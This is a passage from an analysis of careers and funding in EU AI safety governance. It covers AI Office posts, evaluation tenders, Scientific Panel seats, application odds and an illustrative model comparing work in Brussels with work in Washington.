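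Private money in Europe looks small too. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* announces a combined €10 million for public-interest work in general, including digital rights, so only part of it could go to catastrophic risks. By comparison, Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes, directed more than $60 million in 2025, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an American political group in February 2026.

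That gap may narrow. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put the EU furthest ahead because its AI Office was about to gain binding powers over frontier AI. Donors who agree will look for projects in Brussels, and the first to do so will have the best choice of projects.

### What a technical researcher can do

The most direct option is a job in the AI Office. The European Commission expects to fill about 40 contract posts there in 2027 if the budget allows (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Technology specialists would build and run evaluations of models, join the teams that investigate possible infringements, and watch for new risks. The Commission wants people who know about subjects such as attacking models to find their weaknesses, protecting model weights, loss of control, AI chips or forecasting.

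The same call is open to lawyers with at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on work on investigations or compliance. It also has places for operations specialists, who track what each developer has told the Office and whether any have missed a deadline. This role could suit someone who is neither an engineer nor a lawyer.

Engineers and lawyers need each other in this work. A lawyer can establish that a developer had a duty to test for loss of control, but an engineer has to judge whether the test would have detected it. A lobbyist can't do either job but may persuade a finance minister not to cut the engineers' and lawyers' posts.

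Researchers can also test models for the AI Office under contract. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI won the CBRN lot with SaferAI and SecureBio, which studies biological threats. Over three years, they will hold workshops with the AI Office, propose risk thresholds, develop evaluation tools and test frontier models. The thresholds could matter most, because the AI Office could compare a developer's own judgement with them.

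The weapons lot is worth about €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year shared among three partners and three subcontractors. That would pay for five people at €120,000 each. If the other lots also last three years, the whole tender comes to about €3 million a year. With a budget that small, one more good evaluator would be a noticeable addition. Not all the winners are safety organisations, either. The work on risks to society went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

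A seat on the Scientific Panel takes less time and suits an academic who doesn't want to move. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, says ten of the panel's 60 members belong to it. The European Commission (2025) appoints members in a personal capacity and makes them declare their interests. Terms last two years and are renewable, so the next general round is unlikely before mid-2028. The Commission allows at most three people of any one nationality, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden already have three. A candidate from Slovenia therefore faces less competition than an equally good one from Italy.

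Technical standards are a slower route, which usually starts with a national standards body. The Commission also has an Advisory Forum on standards and other matters (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The forum has 174 members, which leaves each of them little time to speak (Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026)).

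A researcher can also influence the rules without taking a policy job. Signatories to the Code often commit to using state-of-the-art methods, so publishing a cheaper or more reliable test for deception raises the standard for all of them, provided that someone in the AI Office notices the test and insists that they use it.

### Ways in, and the odds

The estimate that 5 per cent of applicants would pass the Commission's 2026 entry-level competition was far too high. It was based on about 25,000 applicants, as in 2019, but EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, counted 174,727 in *AD5 Graduates* (2026). The reserve list has 1,490 places, so under 0.9 per cent of applicants can pass.

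Getting on the list doesn't guarantee a job. Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026), in *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, expected about 750 people to get permanent posts, or 0.4 per cent of applicants. In 2019 the list had only 147 places, but most people on it seem to have been hired, or about 0.6 per cent of applicants. So although the list now has ten times as many places, a permanent job is no easier to get. A well-prepared candidate has better odds, since many of the 174,727 applicants will not study for the tests or even sit them.

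| Route | Who can apply | Places | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level competition, 2026 | EU citizens with a degree | 1,490 on the list, about 750 jobs | 0.9% for the list, 0.4% for a job |
| Commission traineeship | Mostly EU citizens | About 840 per session | 7.5% get in (2019–2022); 10–20% of those stay on |
| AI Office contract posts, 2027 | EU citizens who pass a test | About 40 | Not published |
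| Scientific Panel, 2026 | Experts independent of AI companies | 60 | Under 6% |

The traineeship lasts five months and starts twice a year. Multiplying the chances of success at its two stages gives an applicant about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with a temporary contract, in any department. Nationality makes a large difference because the Commission preselects trainees by country. From 2019 to 2022, 32 per cent of Estonian applicants got in, compared with 6 per cent of Italians. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, says that trainees with a background in law, economics or a technical subject find it easier to stay. It also recommends a year or two of work experience first.

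A machine-learning researcher should look at the AI Office's own posts instead. Applicants must be EU citizens, have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another, and take a multiple-choice test. The deadline for the 2027 posts was 8 September 2026. The Commission keeps applicants' names in a database and consults it when a vacancy arises, so newcomers have to wait for the next call. Contracts run for one year and can be extended to a maximum of six. Existing staff can become permanent through internal competitions, among other routes. EU Training, which sells exam courses, lists one in June 2026 with 100 places.

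These posts have probably attracted far fewer qualified people than the general competition. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with European nationality is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 are lightly taxed but cannot compete with those of AI companies. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Office still hadn't filled the post in autumn 2025.

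This shortage raises the counterfactual impact of anyone who gets in. If the runner-up for a post would have done it 80 per cent as well, the person who gets it adds only a fifth of what she does. But all her work in the first year is a gain if the post would otherwise have stayed empty for that year. The general competition has more than a hundred applicants per place, including many capable runners-up.

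Hardly any traineeships go to people without EU citizenship, but they have a better chance of getting roles outside the Commission's staff. Thirteen of the 60 panel members are from outside the EU, including two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese researcher. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American organisations, so an engineer in California or Massachusetts can work on European enforcement without moving.

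### Which skills carry over

Evaluation skills transfer well between jurisdictions and employers. SecureBio won a contract to develop biological evaluations for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it won its share of the European one (SecureBio, 2026). Both contracts require the same test questions and laboratory knowledge, though the legal consequences of a bad result differ. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Grosse-Holz had earlier moved from AISI to the AI Office. Someone who has spent three years finding flaws in frontier models can also expect job offers from the companies that make them.

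EU contacts and knowledge of how the EU makes decisions are worth much less elsewhere, and most legal training is worth much less outside the legal system it was for. An American lawyer who has run investigations knows how to get documents from a reluctant company, but she doesn't know EU procedure, and the AI Office asks for experience in EU law.

How much this matters depends on how likely the EU is to lose its influence over AI. Suppose there is an even chance of that within three years. An evaluator who would keep 90 per cent of her usefulness after a move can then expect to keep 95 per cent on average, while a specialist in EU legislation who would keep 30 per cent can expect to keep 65 per cent.

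But the specialist may not have to leave Brussels. In December 2025 the Commission proposed requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would make it harder to build a biological weapon with or without AI's help. An official who had worked on weapons risks from AI could move to that proposal and still use her contacts and most of her expertise. EU experience is therefore more likely to stay useful to people who care about several causes than to people who care only about frontier models.

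### A worked comparison

The value of going to a particular capital can be written as a product of three things:

value = how much its decisions matter × chance of reaching a role with influence × change one person makes there

The last input already accounts for how many others do the work and how well the runner-up would have done. All the numbers in the table are illustrative. EU decisions have a weight of 1 and US decisions a weight of 5, because the US government can affect models that companies never sell in Europe. One person changes twice as much in Brussels as in the US because the teams in Brussels are small.

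| Who decides | Where | Decisions matter | Chance of a role | Change made | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European machine-learning researcher | Brussels | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| | Washington | 5 | 3% | 1 | 0.15 |
| American lawyer | Brussels | 1 | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| | Washington | 5 | 20% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Funder, one grant | Brussels | 1 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| | Washington | 5 | 20% | 1 | 1.00 |

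The researcher should go to Brussels, where she would achieve about three times as much as in Washington. The lawyer should stay at home, and the gap between her two options is much wider. The funder can hire locally, so she gets the better chance in each place. Her first grant should go to Washington. These results are consistent with Torges's view that fit is the best reason for working on Europe.

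London is about as good an option for the researcher as Brussels. Suppose she thinks AISI's tests matter as much as the AI Office's decisions, and gives herself a 40 per cent chance of a job at AISI because it hires faster and pays better. Suppose also that she would change half as much there as in Brussels, because AISI's technical team is much larger. The estimate for London is then 0.40. She could reasonably apply to both and take whichever offer arrives first.

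### How much better access in Europe has to be

If American decisions matter five times as much as European ones, and one person can influence them equally in either place, Brussels is the better choice only for someone whose chance of getting an influential role is more than five times as high there as in Washington. A person with a 4 per cent chance in Washington would need more than a 20 per cent chance in Brussels. For anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance in Washington, Brussels can't be the better choice, because even a guaranteed role there would be worth no more than that chance.

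The required advantage shrinks if one person changes more in Brussels:

chance in Brussels ÷ chance in Washington > 5 ÷ (change made in Brussels ÷ change made in Washington)

If one person changes twice as much in Brussels as in Washington (the figure in the table), access in Brussels has to be 2.5 times as good. The researcher's access is more than eight times as good. If one person changes five times as much in Brussels, equal access is enough. If AI Office staff write good evaluations that their superiors never use, one person might change only half as much as in Washington, and access in Brussels would have to be ten times as good.

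### Which input moves the result most

Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore those that vary most between people or that people are most likely to get wrong. Access varies most between people. The researcher and the lawyer have the same numbers for how much decisions matter and how much one person changes, and differ only in their chances of getting a role. That difference turns a threefold advantage for Brussels into a 25-fold advantage for Washington.

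An EU passport can change these chances. An American lawyer with a grandparent born in Ireland can usually become an Irish citizen. If she also gained the experience in EU law that the AI Office asks for, her chance in Brussels might rise from 2 to 20 per cent. Washington's advantage would then fall from 25 times to 2.5 times. On these numbers she would still do better in Washington, but a modest doubt about whether American decisions matter five times as much would be enough to change her mind.

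For the researcher, any one input would have to be wrong by a factor of more than three to make Washington the better choice:

- American decisions matter 17 times as much as European ones, instead of five.
- Her chance in Washington is above 10 per cent, instead of 3.
- Her chance in Brussels is below 7.5 per cent, instead of 25.
- She would change less than 0.6 in Brussels, instead of 2.

American decisions probably wouldn't matter 17 times as much without a federal law that grants real inspection powers. Her access could change if an American think tank offered her a job and was willing to sponsor a visa, or if the AI Office rejected her. The change she would make in Brussels is the hardest input to check because it rests largely on what Commission staff say about their own jobs. She can test her access within a few months by applying in both places, and she can ask people in the safety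 unit what happened to the last evaluation they proposed.

For a funder, access matters much less, and the answer depends on how much American decisions matter and how much one person can change in each city. In the table, work in Washington is worth twice as much as work in Brussels. Brussels would be the better choice if American decisions mattered less than 2.5 times as much as European ones, or if one person could change more than four times as much in Brussels as in Washington. Both are plausible while Congress passes nothing and the AI Office is short of evaluators.

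A large funder also has to allow for diminishing returns. Suppose each grant is €1 million, and each further grant in Washington is worth 20 per cent less than the one before: 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41. The first grant in Brussels is worth 0.50. A funder with €1 million should spend it in Washington, but one with €5 million should make four grants there and one in Brussels, because a fifth grant in Washington would achieve less than the first in Brussels.

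A foundation could pay for another engineer in one of the testing groups, although the AI Office would have to know about the funding, and money from anyone with shares in an AI company would cast doubt on the results. It could also support good candidates while they wait for the Commission to finish hiring them. A €20,000 stipend might cover four or five months, and if it stops one qualified person from taking another job, it could add as much as a far larger research grant. A foundation can't top up an official's salary, since EU staff may not accept outside pay for their work without permission.
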